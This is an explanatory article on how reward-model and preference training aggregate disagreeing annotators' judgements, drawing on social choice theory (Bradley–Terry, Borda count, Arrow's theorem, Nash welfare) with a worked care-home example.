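# How multiple reward signals are combined into a collective value when models are trained on preferences

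## What is combined when a model is trained on several preference signals?

Preference training is the stage in which people's judgements of a language model's outputs are used to change what it produces. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus and so can continue almost any text, good or bad. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer.

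People disagree, and one person may want several things at once. But the finished model has one set of weights and gives one distribution of answers to each prompt, so some step in training has to settle the conflicts. That step applies an aggregation rule, a function that turns many evaluations into one ranking, choice or distribution. Developers seldom write it down as an aggregation rule. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of machine-learned decision mechanisms, describe loss functions themselves as implicit aggregation rules.

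### The training pipeline

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes three phases of training a model on preferences. First, the developer fine-tunes the pretrained model on good example answers to produce the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over outputs $y$ for each prompt $x$. Second, the reference policy produces pairs of answers, human labelers mark the one they prefer in each pair, and the developer fits a reward model $r(x,y)$, a function that scores any output by how well people would like it. Third, the developer trains the policy to earn high scores.

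Fitting scores to choices requires an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one output beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A gap of 0 means a coin toss, a gap of 1 means that the better output wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Maximum likelihood then gives the loss, summed over all comparisons in which a labeler preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$:

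$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

Only differences between scores matter, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing, and the reward has no natural zero. Its unit depends on how random the choices are. A labeler who picks the same way 95 times in 100 produces a larger gap in reward than one who does so 73 times, regardless of how strongly either one feels.

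The third phase maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy away from the reference:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The penalty keeps the policy near the outputs on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety. For a single prompt, a little algebra turns this objective into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta \log Z$, with

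$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, which is the old policy times the exponential of the scaled reward, with $Z$ making the probabilities sum to one. When $\beta$ is small, a slight difference in reward moves a lot of probability. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note that training can in this way magnify aggregation errors that looked minor in the reward model. Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here.

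Direct Preference Optimization, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, keeps the same objective but inverts the formula for $\pi^*$ to fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Other pipelines replace the reward model with a second language model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a judge for Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection. The judge, calibrated with human labels, compares each answer with a fixed alternative on nine attributes and returns one of five levels.

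### Where several signals come from

The most obvious source of multiple preference signals is that different people do the judging. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five prompt–response pairs for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. Ratings of the same pair differed in 85.3% of cases, though even a 4 and a 5 on a five-point scale counted as disagreement, and the prompts all concerned gender, which invites dispute. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that labelers choosing the better of two summaries, a less contentious task, agreed with each other 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

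One person can also produce several signals by applying several criteria. Of the responses that Ali and colleagues' participants found emotionally aware, 20.8% were also rated toxic. The criteria seem to agree more in Reflection's data, where a factor analysis of the ratings found one dominant "quality" factor that correlated at 0.95 with overall preference. Yet the weights of the criteria changed as the model improved. Coverage counted most when annotators judged early, weak versions, but focus later became more important relative to it, so a fixed trade-off between the two would have become outdated. Training on several rewards at once has become common enough that NVIDIA's *GDPO* (2026) offers an algorithm that normalises each reward separately to preserve the differences between them.

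Preference signals can also combine over successive rounds of training, which is less visible. Developers and users both practise curation, the selection of some of a model's outputs to serve as training data. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models a developer who chooses which outputs to train on and a public that then upvotes and shares some of the new model's outputs. Those outputs enter the next training set. The developer and the public never label the same pair of outputs, so their preferences are combined only through the training data.

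### Four places to merge them

Suppose a user asks whether to move an ageing father into a care home. The reference policy gives two answers equally often: A recommends the move, while B sets out the considerations without making a recommendation. One group, 60% of annotators, picks A in 73% of comparisons. The other 40% pick B in 95% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's reward minus B's is $+1$ for the larger group and $-3$ for the smaller. Let $\beta$ be 0.5, with each group weighted by its size.

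| Where the signals merge | What happens | Share of answer A afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Labels pooled | 46% of all labels favour A, so one reward model fits a gap of −0.17 | 42% |
| Scores added | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−3) = −0.6 | 23% |
| Policies mixed | the larger group's policy (A in 88% of answers) responds 60% of the time, the smaller group's (A in 0.2%) otherwise | 53% |
| Selected data mixed | each group picks its share of the training data, for one round | 46% |

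The same people with the same opinions yield a model that recommends the care home in anything from 23% to 53% of its answers.

Developers ordinarily pool all comparisons into one dataset, and the fitted reward reproduces the pooled frequency. (With many outputs, the resulting ranking matches the Borda count, a known voting rule.) Developers often discard some labels first. Halpern and colleagues observe that many prominent deployments keep only the majority's label for each pair. On the care-home prompt, that would reduce support for A from 46% to zero. The loss would then have no finite minimum for this pair, and training would keep widening the gap in B's favour until something else stopped it. Reflection had five annotators label each pair and took the mean of the three who agreed most, so on a clean three-to-two split the two dissenting labels have no effect. The choice affects the model.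 When Ali and colleagues fine-tuned models on toxicity ratings, keeping every rating reduced toxicity by roughly 53% more than majority voting did.

Adding scores requires a reward model for each group or criterion. The result in the example is so low because adding rewards amounts to multiplying policies. The merged policy is proportional to $\pi_1^{0.6}\,\pi_2^{0.4}$, a weighted geometric mean, so an answer that either group's policy almost excludes stays rare. The sum also treats the smaller group's $-3$ as a strong preference, although the data show only that the preference is consistent. Developers also combine criteria by operations other than addition. Reflection multiplied the preference reward by factors from two graders, one penalising needless content such as follow-up questions and the other penalising withheld content.

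Mixing policies means training specialists separately and combining them afterwards. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, tested several ways to do this for mathematics, instruction following and software engineering, on a scale where 0 is the starting model and 1 matches each specialist. Averaging the specialists' weights scored 0.33, and fine-tuning on their outputs scored 0.82. Joint training on pooled prompts, without specialists, scored 0.88. In their own method, which scored 0.94, the new model writes an answer and the specialist for that domain supplies a target distribution at every token. Because each prompt has only one specialist as its teacher, the experiment provides little evidence about how to combine specialists that disagree on the same prompt.

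Reflection used a similar method but let its two specialists share some prompts. For instruction following, a 50–50 draw decided which specialist supervised each attempt. How the teachers' policies are combined depends on the training loss, which here is the KL divergence from the student to whichever teacher was drawn. The distribution that minimises a weighted sum of such divergences is again the geometric mean of the teachers' policies, rather than a mixture of them. With the two groups' policies as teachers, a 60–40 draw, and each answer treated as a single token, the student would recommend the care home 23% of the time, the same as if the scores had been added.

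The last place to merge is the training data itself. In the procedure that Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, analyse, the current model $p_t$ generates a pool of candidates. A random draw selects reward $r_1$ with probability $q$ and $r_2$ otherwise, and one candidate wins with probability proportional to $e^{r}$. The next model learns to imitate the winners. With a large pool,

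$$p_{t+1}(y) = q\,\frac{p_t(y)\,e^{r_1(y)}}{Z_1} + (1-q)\,\frac{p_t(y)\,e^{r_2(y)}}{Z_2},$$

where each $Z_i$ is the average of $e^{r_i}$ under the current model. Each term is the closed form from the pipeline again, with $\beta = 1$, which is why one round moves the example only to 46%. The next round starts from there.

### Noise, or a difference in values?

Which of these results is right depends on what the disagreement is. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that RLHF methods assume a single true reward function, which human choices reflect up to noise. Under that assumption, annotators are interchangeable and more labels bring the estimate closer to the truth. Mixing policies would make no sense, since it would mean knowingly giving the worse answer part of the time. For example, Rafailov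 and colleagues note that a developer may want a model to learn about a misconception that half of people hold, but not to assert it in half of its answers.

Some disagreement is plainly noise. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF paper, reports significant disagreement even between labelers who understood the task alike and were trying to be consistent. In the summarisation study, taking the most common label from three people raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Averaging therefore helped, but less than it would have if all the disagreement were noise. If every labeler matched the researchers independently 72% of the time on every pair, a majority of three would match them 81% of the time. The shortfall could come from differences in difficulty between pairs, errors in the researchers' own labels, or a leaning that the labelers shared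 and the researchers did not.

Other disagreement correlates with raters' demographics, which independent noise would not. In Ali and colleagues' data, men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. Agreement within each group was still modest, with reliability coefficients between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity, so members of a group did not share a single opinion. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces many conflicts to differences over personal taste, how a response should be organised, and refusals. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels come from people who had no preference until someone asked.

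One dataset can contain both careless labels and real disagreement. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical model meant to remove the former while keeping the latter, although *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) calls telling them apart a practical challenge. Even with better statistics, how to treat disagreement would also depend on what the labels are for. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgement, annotators who supply independent evidence about some fact, and annotators who have authority to decide as representatives of the public. An annotator who disagrees with the designers has made a mistake in the first role but cast a vote in the third. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into dimensions and choosing the role for each. This seems right for the care-home prompt, because evidence can settle whether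 a care home offers nursing at night but not how freely a model should give family advice.

### How this differs from an election

If annotators are treated as voters, voting theory becomes relevant to preference learning, but it applies only partly. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, compare the two settings. An election has a fixed, finite list of candidates, whereas the options in preference learning are all possible pairs of a prompt and a response, which nobody can list. Voting theorists often assume that every voter ranks every candidate, but an annotator compares only a handful of outputs. The prompts are often picked by hand, and there is no guarantee about which annotators judge which outputs. Preference learning also has to produce a function that can score outputs no one has seen, while an election only has to produce a winner.

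Halpern and colleagues say that learned preferences must generalise to new responses, to new prompts, and from the sampled annotators to the wider population. They add that the reward model matters only through the policy it produces, so scores that look fair can still lead to an unfair distribution of answers.

The care-home prompt may therefore never appear in training. Its score would then depend on other prompts, perhaps about schools or divorce, and on whoever happened to label them. If the smaller group supplied only a fifth of the labels on family matters, the pooled preference for A would change from 46% to 59%, even though no one had decided that this group should count for less.

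Some standard requirements on voting rules matter less here. A ban on ties means little when the result is a score, and Dai and Fleisig consider strategic voting less of a concern when there are so many options. Other requirements still apply in modified form. Their version of unanimity requires that when everyone in the population prefers one output to another by more than some margin, the learned score is higher for the preferred output, even if no annotator ever saw either one.

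## What can "collective value" mean in social choice theory?

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one ranking or decision. Its aggregation rules fall into three broad families. The first works on rankings. The second, called social welfare functions, works on utilities, which are numbers for how good each option is for each person. The third returns a lottery, a set of probabilities over the options, while the other rules usually return a single winner. Lotteries are less unusual in training than in politics because a language model's policy is already a lottery over outputs.

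The care-home prompt can serve as a test case for all three. Besides A, which recommends the move, and B, which recommends nothing, there is now an answer C, which sets out the considerations and ends with a tentative recommendation. Leave the earlier comparison data aside and suppose that the developer knows how much each group values each answer:

| Answer | Larger group (60%) | Smaller group (40%) |
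|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.55 |

### Rules on rankings

The larger group ranks the answers A, C, B, and the smaller group ranks them B, C, A. The Borda count gives an option the most points for each person who ranks it first, one fewer for each who ranks it second, and so on. Rescaling the total gives the Borda score, which is the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers the option to a randomly drawn alternative. A scores 0.6, C scores 0.5 and B scores 0.4.

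A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Option A is a Condorcet winner because 60% of people prefer it to B and 60% prefer it to C. Copeland's rule scores each option by the number of these votes it wins minus the number it loses, so A scores 2, C scores 0 and B scores −2.

So A wins by all of these standards, and it would still win if C were worth 0.99 to both groups. C would then be a nearly perfect compromise, but the rankings would be the same, so a rule that receives only rankings would give the same result.

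The rules can also pick different winners. Suppose one person ranks four options w, x, y, z and two others rank them x, w, y, z. The Borda count gives four points for first place, three for second, two for third and one for last, so x beats w by 11 to 10. If the first person moves x to the bottom, giving w, y, z, x, then w beats x by 10 to 9, even though nobody has changed how they rank w against x. But x is still the Condorcet winner, because two of the three people rank it above every other option.

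Sometimes no Condorcet winner exists. *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (Arrow, 1950) begins with the classic case, in which one person ranks three options in the order x, y, z, a second ranks them y, z, x, and a third ranks them z, x, y. Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. Majority preference is circular, so there is no best option to train towards.

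### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow wanted to know whether some other rule could turn rankings into a collective ranking without such trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in the form that has since become standard:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
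- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x against y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others think.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule satisfies all five conditions. In his 1950 version, he started from slightly different conditions and derived respect for unanimity, which the modern list assumes.

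The proof is short for two people, Ann and Bob, who never rank two options equal. Suppose the collective ranking puts some option x above another option y when Ann prefers x and Bob prefers y. Let Ann rank x, y, z and let Bob rank y, z, x. The collective ranking has x above y by assumption and y above z by unanimity, so it must have x above z. By independence, this result can't depend on how either person ranks y, so x is above z whenever Ann prefers x and Bob prefers z. Repeating the step with other rankings extends Ann's power to every pair, which makes her a dictator. By the same argument, Bob is a dictator if the collective ranking follows his preference on any pair where they disagree. The only remaining possibility is that the collective ranking ties every pair on which they disagree. Let Ann rank x, y, z and Bob rank z, x, y. They disagree about x and z, and about y and z, so all three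 options tie. This violates unanimity, because both people prefer x to y.

Ann and Bob need not be people for this argument to work. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out, the theorem also covers a single decision maker who ranks options by several criteria. The philosopher Susan Hurley objected to one such application, arguing that a moral criterion, unlike a person, can rank given options only one way, so a rule need not handle every combination of rankings.

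Critics have attacked independence more than any other condition. Majority voting satisfies it and the Borda count does not, as the example with w and x showed. Arrow defended it with the example of an election in which a candidate dies after the polls close. Two voters rank the candidates x, y, z, w and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. By the Borda count x wins, but if y dies and the officials recount the remaining names, x and z tie, although every voter preferred x to y. The example fits the condition poorly, because the condition concerns changes in people's preferences, and here only the list of candidates changes. Arrow later added that nobody can observe preferences among unavailable options. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, traces the condition to unreflective logical positivism and considers it an unfortunate idea.

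In preference training, the developer decides which outputs annotators compare, so a rule that violates independence of irrelevant alternatives lets that choice affect the result. But a ranking's only hint about how strongly someone prefers one output to another is where they place the other outputs, and independence forbids using it.

Other solutions keep independence and relax a different condition. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting produces no cycles when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie on one line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. The three care-home answers fit this pattern if people place them on a line from directive to neutral, in the order A, C, B. The median voter's favourite then wins, which is again A because 60%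 of people favour it.

People can also grade options. Ranking options by their median grade satisfies versions of all Arrow's conditions restated for grades. This is relevant to annotation because many labelers already rate outputs on a scale. However, a grade such as "good" has to mean roughly the same thing to everyone. If people may have very different thresholds for awarding each grade, the grades carry no more information than rankings do, and an impossibility result similar to Arrow's applies.

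### Welfare functions on utilities

The care-home table uses von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, in which the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. A value of 0.55 for C therefore means that the group is indifferent between getting C for certain and taking a gamble with a 55% chance of its favourite answer and a 45% chance of its least favourite.

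Let $u_i$ be the utility of group $i$ and $w_i$ its share of the population. The three best-known welfare functions are

$$W_{\text{util}} = \sum_i w_i u_i, \qquad W_{\text{Nash}} = \prod_i u_i^{\,w_i}, \qquad W_{\text{egal}} = \min_i u_i .$$

Suppose 60 people have utility $u_1$ and 40 have utility $u_2$. Utilitarian welfare is the weighted sum $0.6u_1 + 0.4u_2$, Nash welfare is the product $u_1^{0.6}u_2^{0.4}$, and egalitarian welfare, also known as maximin, is the minimum $\min(u_1, u_2)$. The exponents in the product reflect the number of people in each group, since multiplying all hundred utilities gives $u_1^{60}u_2^{40}$, which ranks options exactly as $u_1^{0.6}u_2^{0.4}$ does. Group size does not affect the minimum.

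On the care-home prompt, the weighted sum selects A, which scores 0.60, against 0.55 for C and 0.40 for B. Mixing answers cannot improve on that, because the sum for a mixture is an average of the sums for its parts. The minimum selects C, which gives both groups 0.55, while an even mixture of A and B would give each group 0.50.

Nash welfare selects a mixture. If the model gives A with probability $a$ and C otherwise, the groups' expected utilities are $0.55+0.45a$ and $0.55(1-a)$. Maximising $0.6\ln u_1 + 0.4\ln u_2$ leads to

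$$\frac{0.27}{0.55+0.45a} = \frac{0.4}{1-a},$$

and hence $a = 1/9$. The model would give A in about 11% of its answers and C in about 89%, for utilities of 0.60 and 0.49. The optimum is very flat, though. Giving C every time has a Nash welfare of 0.550, compared with 0.553 for the best mixture.

All three functions belong to one family, the power means:

$$M_p(u) = \Big(\sum_i w_i u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

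Setting $p=1$ gives the weighted sum, letting $p$ approach 0 gives the product, and letting it fall to $-\infty$ gives the minimum. Lowering $p$ gives more weight to improvements for the worse-off. On the care-home prompt, the best share of A is 100% at $p=1$, 22% at $p=0.5$, 11% at $p=0$ and 6% at $p=-1$, and it approaches 0% as $p$ falls to $-\infty$. Philosophers call the functions with $p$ between 0 and 1 prioritarian.

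### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Numerical utilities alone do not avoid Arrow's theorem. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that the impossibility persists if utilities cannot be compared between people. Each person's scale can then be stretched and shifted separately, so a gap of 1 between two options carries the same information as a gap of 100. The size of a gap means something only relative to a third option, which Arrow's independence condition excludes when comparing two options. For any pair, the utilities therefore show only which option each person prefers, as a ranking would.

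Once utilities are comparable between people in some respect, rules exist that satisfy all of Arrow's conditions. Ranking options by the sum of utilities requires comparable units, so that one person's gain can be weighed against another's loss, but each person's zero can lie anywhere. Ranking by the minimum requires comparable levels, since it depends on who is worst off. Ranking by the product requires only a meaningful zero for each person, because rescaling one person's utilities multiplies every option's product by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged.

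Rewriting the smaller group's numbers makes the difference visible:

| Rule | Original numbers | Smaller group's utilities doubled | 1 added to smaller group's utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A | B | A |
| Minimum | C | 35% A, 65% C | A |
| Weighted Nash welfare | 11% A, 89% C | 11% A, 89% C | A |

If the doubled figures describe the same preferences as the originals, then when a developer uses the sum, an arbitrary choice of units determines whether the model recommends the care home.

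A common remedy is to set everyone's worst option to 0 and best option to 1, as the original table does. This supplies a common unit by convention, but the unit then depends on which options are on the list. If we add a rude answer D, which the smaller group values at 0, like A, and the larger group values at −1, the larger group's rescaled utilities are 1 for A, 0.775 for C, 0.5 for B and 0 for D. The weighted sum is now 0.60 for A, 0.69 for C and 0.70 for B. Adding an answer that nobody would choose has changed the winner from A to B, which violates independence.

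Theorists have long disagreed about whether utilities can really be compared between people. Arrow thought it made no sense to add utilities that exist in different minds. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replied that people compare utilities all the time, for example when they give a spare concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most. Such judgements rest on a rough theory of how upbringing, circumstances and temperament shape enjoyment, and they are not meaningless just because they are often wrong. He admitted that some cases are harder, such as people who claim great pleasure from an art form that the observer does not enjoy. He also noted that anyone who accepts von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and can compare utility levels between people can also compare utility differences.

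The product looks attractive here because it requires the least, but it runs into problems when utilities can be negative or zero. In *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, Weymark and Tsui (1997) asked which continuous rules respect unanimity when each person's utility has a fixed zero and an arbitrary unit. If all utilities are positive or zero, the only such rules are products with exponents. If utilities may also be negative, only dictatorships remain. As the philosopher Nebel observes, dictatorship then follows from a weaker assumption than the one behind the usual continuous version of Arrow's result. The product also can't distinguish between outcomes in which someone's utility is zero. For example, it ranks the utilities (1, 0) and (0.5, 0) as equal, although the first is better for one person and worse for no one.

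Bradley–Terry rewards have no natural zero and no common unit, so rewards fitted separately to each group do not allow any of the three comparisons without further assumptions.

### Bargaining and the product

The product first arose as the answer to a different question. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can cooperate in several ways, each giving them a pair of utilities. The set of feasible pairs is convex, because they can agree to draw lots. One pair $(d_1, d_2)$ is the disagreement point, which is what they get if they do not cooperate. Nash required a solution to be

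- efficient, so that no feasible pair gives both people more;
- symmetric, so that two people in identical positions gain equally;
- independent of the units in which either person's utility is measured;
- stable when options disappear, so that if the solution of a larger problem is still feasible in a smaller one, it is the solution there too.

The last condition fits Arrow's story of the dead candidate better than Arrow's own condition does. Together the four leave exactly one solution, the feasible pair that maximises

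$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2).$$

To see why, we can measure utility from the disagreement point and choose units so that the feasible pair with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible pair can then have a total above 2, because mixing a little of such a pair with (1, 1) would give a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the two people and has one side along the line $u_1+u_2=2$. If every pair in the square were feasible, symmetry and efficiency would make (1, 1) the solution. By the last condition, (1, 1) is also the solution for the original set, which lies inside the square and contains (1, 1).

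In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions. In the solution, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, so Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. If Bill kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack would gain 4, which gives a larger total (18 instead of 17) but a smaller product (56 instead of 60).

Dropping symmetry allows unequal weights, and the solution then maximises $\prod_i (u_i-d_i)^{w_i}$. Weighted Nash welfare is the special case in which disagreement is worth zero to everyone. Changing the disagreement values changes the outcome. Suppose that without an agreement the model would give each group's favourite answer in proportion to the group's size, which is worth 0.6 to the larger group and 0.4 to the smaller. The weighted solution then gives A 21% of the time instead of 11%. Real bargainers already have a fallback, but in preference training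 someone has to choose one. When Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura turned Nash's idea into a social welfare function in 1979, they set the zero at a state that is among the worst imaginable for everyone.

Conditions other than Nash's can also be reasonable. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms leads to a different unique solution, which gives both parties the same fraction of the most that each could have gained. If both parties get zero when they disagree, this solution is C.

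### Harsanyi's case for the sum

John Harsanyi gave the main axiomatic argument for adding utilities in 1955. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, states the result as follows. Suppose that every individual has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function $u_i$, and that the collective's preferences among lotteries also follow from such a function, $u$. Suppose further that the collective is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Then

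$$u = \sum_i a_i u_i + b$$

for some constants $a_i$ and $b$.

The proof starts from the indifference condition, which implies that collective utility can depend only on the list of individual utilities. Mixing two lotteries averages each individual's utility and the collective utility in the same proportion. The function that maps individual utilities to collective utility therefore preserves averages, so it must be linear, up to a constant.

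The conditions so far allow the weights $a_i$ to be negative. In Mongin's version, no weight is negative if the collective ranks x at least as high as y whenever everyone does. The weights are all strictly positive if, in addition, the collective ranks x above y whenever at least one person does and nobody ranks y above x. Doubling the smaller group's utilities and halving its weight leaves the collective ranking unchanged, so the theorem alone does not determine how much each group counts. Sen also objected that Harsanyi's theorem takes one fixed set of utilities, so the weights could change whenever people's preferences do. Mongin answered this part of the objection by proving a version in which the same weights apply to every possible set of utilities, provided that an independence condition like Arrow's holds. Equal weights still require a separate symmetry condition. Fleurbaey and Mongin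 (2015) recount that Sen also doubted that the theorem had much to do with utilitarianism.

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the collective has von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences among lotteries, which means it cannot rank a mixture above both of its parts. Nash welfare violates this assumption. On the care-home prompt, A alone and B alone each have a Nash welfare of 0, while an even mixture of the two has 0.5. Someone who favours the sum can point out that every answer the mixture produces is still either A or B, and mixing makes neither better. Someone who favours the product can answer that a fair chance is itself worth something to the group that would otherwise get nothing. This second argument is stronger for a model that answers the same question thousands of times than for a single decision, because the mixture then divides the answers between the groups, though it does little for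 a user who asks once.

### Rules that return a lottery

Random dictatorship draws one person at random and adopts that person's favourite option. On the care-home prompt, it selects A 60% of the time and B 40%. It needs only each person's first choice, not full rankings or comparisons of utilities.

It also gives people no reason to lie, since naming a false favourite only takes probability away from the true one. Few rules have this property. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any rule that always picks a single winner, accepts every combination of rankings and has at least three possible winners is either a dictatorship or open to manipulation. In the earlier Borda example, Person 1 could have made w win by insincerely ranking x last. Maximal lotteries, which no other lottery beats in expected majority comparison, use more of the rankings than this rule does.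 They put all their probability on the Condorcet winner if there is one, which here is A.

Random dictatorship ignores compromises. It would never select C, even if everyone valued it at 0.99, because C is nobody's first choice. With the original numbers, it gives the larger group an expected utility of 0.60 and the smaller group 0.40. The weighted Nash mixture of A and C gives the larger group the same 0.60 and raises the smaller group to 0.49, but the developer has to know how much each group values C to find that mixture.

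## Which voting rule does ordinary reward-model training apply?

Ordinary training fits one Bradley–Terry reward to everyone's pooled comparisons. That reward ranks outputs by their Borda scores, provided that each output can take any score and the developer samples pairs evenly. The loss function produces this voting rule even when the annotators' choices do not fit the Bradley–Terry model.

### Why the reward follows the Borda score

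Consider a single prompt. Let $D(y)$ be the probability of drawing output $y$ for a comparison, with the two outputs in a pair drawn independently. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$, and count a comparison of an output with itself as a tie, so that $P(y \succ y) = 1/2$. With unlimited labels, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{y,z} D(y)\,D(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

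Raising $r(y)$ lowers the loss on comparisons that $y$ wins and raises it on comparisons that $y$ loses. The derivative of $\log\sigma(t)$ is $1-\sigma(t)$, and collecting both kinds of term gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\sum_z D(z)\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)\Big].$$

At the minimum this is zero for every output, so

$$\sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = \sum_z D(z)\,P(y \succ z) = \text{Borda}(y).$$

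The left side is the win rate that the fitted rewards predict for $y$, and the right side is its actual win rate. Let $f(t) = \sum_z D(z)\,\sigma(t - r(z))$. The function $f$ does not depend on $y$, and it is strictly increasing because $\sigma$ is. Since $\text{Borda}(y) = f(r(y))$, one output has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The proof assumes that a minimum exists, but none does if one output wins every comparison. Adding a small penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y D(y)\,r(y)^2$ ensures that one exists. The penalty adds $\lambda r(y)$ to the left side, which still increases with $r(y)$, so the ranking is still the Borda ranking.

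Sampling pairs evenly matters more. If the developer compares some pairs more often than independent draws would produce, $f$ is no longer the same for every output and the argument fails. The result also requires that each output's score can be set independently of the others. Real reward models share parameters between outputs, so their rankings can differ from the Borda ranking and can even contradict a unanimous preference.

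### An answer nobody wants can decide the winner

The care-home prompt stays the same, but C is now a careless version of B that leaves out half the considerations. 60% of annotators rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone labels according to their ranking.

A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% of those with C, so its Borda score is 0.6. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for a score of 0.7. C wins 40% against A and none against B, for a score of 0.2. Including comparisons of an answer with itself would change these scores but not their order. Training therefore ranks B first, although a majority prefers A to both of the others.

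Solving the equations above gives B a reward 0.31 higher than A's, and C a reward 1.24 lower than A's. These rewards predict each answer's average win rate correctly and get every individual pair wrong:

| Comparison | Annotators' choices | Prediction of the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

If the developer removes C, A beats B by 0.6 to 0.4 and ranks first. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a reference policy that gives A and B equally often, the trained model would give B 1.8 times as often as A if C were among the compared answers, and A 2.25 times as often as B if C were removed.

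The exact tipping point is easy to find. If C makes up a share $c$ of the sampled answers, then

$$\text{Borda}(B) - \text{Borda}(A) = 0.5\,c - 0.1,$$

so B ranks above A whenever C makes up more than a fifth of the sample. A reference policy that often writes careless answers would therefore lead to B, and a better one that seldom does so would lead to A, with the same annotators holding the same opinions.

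C does carry some information, because the smaller group prefers even this careless answer to A, which hints that it dislikes A strongly. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable answers over those with narrow majority support, and note the standard criticism that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. Either way, it is hard to see why the smaller group's dislike should count for more or less depending on how often the model happened to write C.

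As in the earlier Borda example, people can gain by misreporting their preferences. If just over a third of the larger group claimed to prefer C to B, B's score would fall below 0.6 and A would win.

### From chess tournaments to hidden context

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley–Terry model and its maximum-likelihood fit in 1929 and, as *Extreme Score Distributions in Countable-Outcome Round-Robin Tournaments of Equally Strong Players* (2026) recounts, applied it to the 1924 New York chess tournament. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Lester Ford in 1957. Sports statisticians know the model's link with the Borda count as a simple fact about league tables. When all teams play each other equally often, the model ranks them by games won, a result that *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* treats as familiar. The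 model is useful in sport mainly because schedules are often unbalanced, which makes counting wins unfair.

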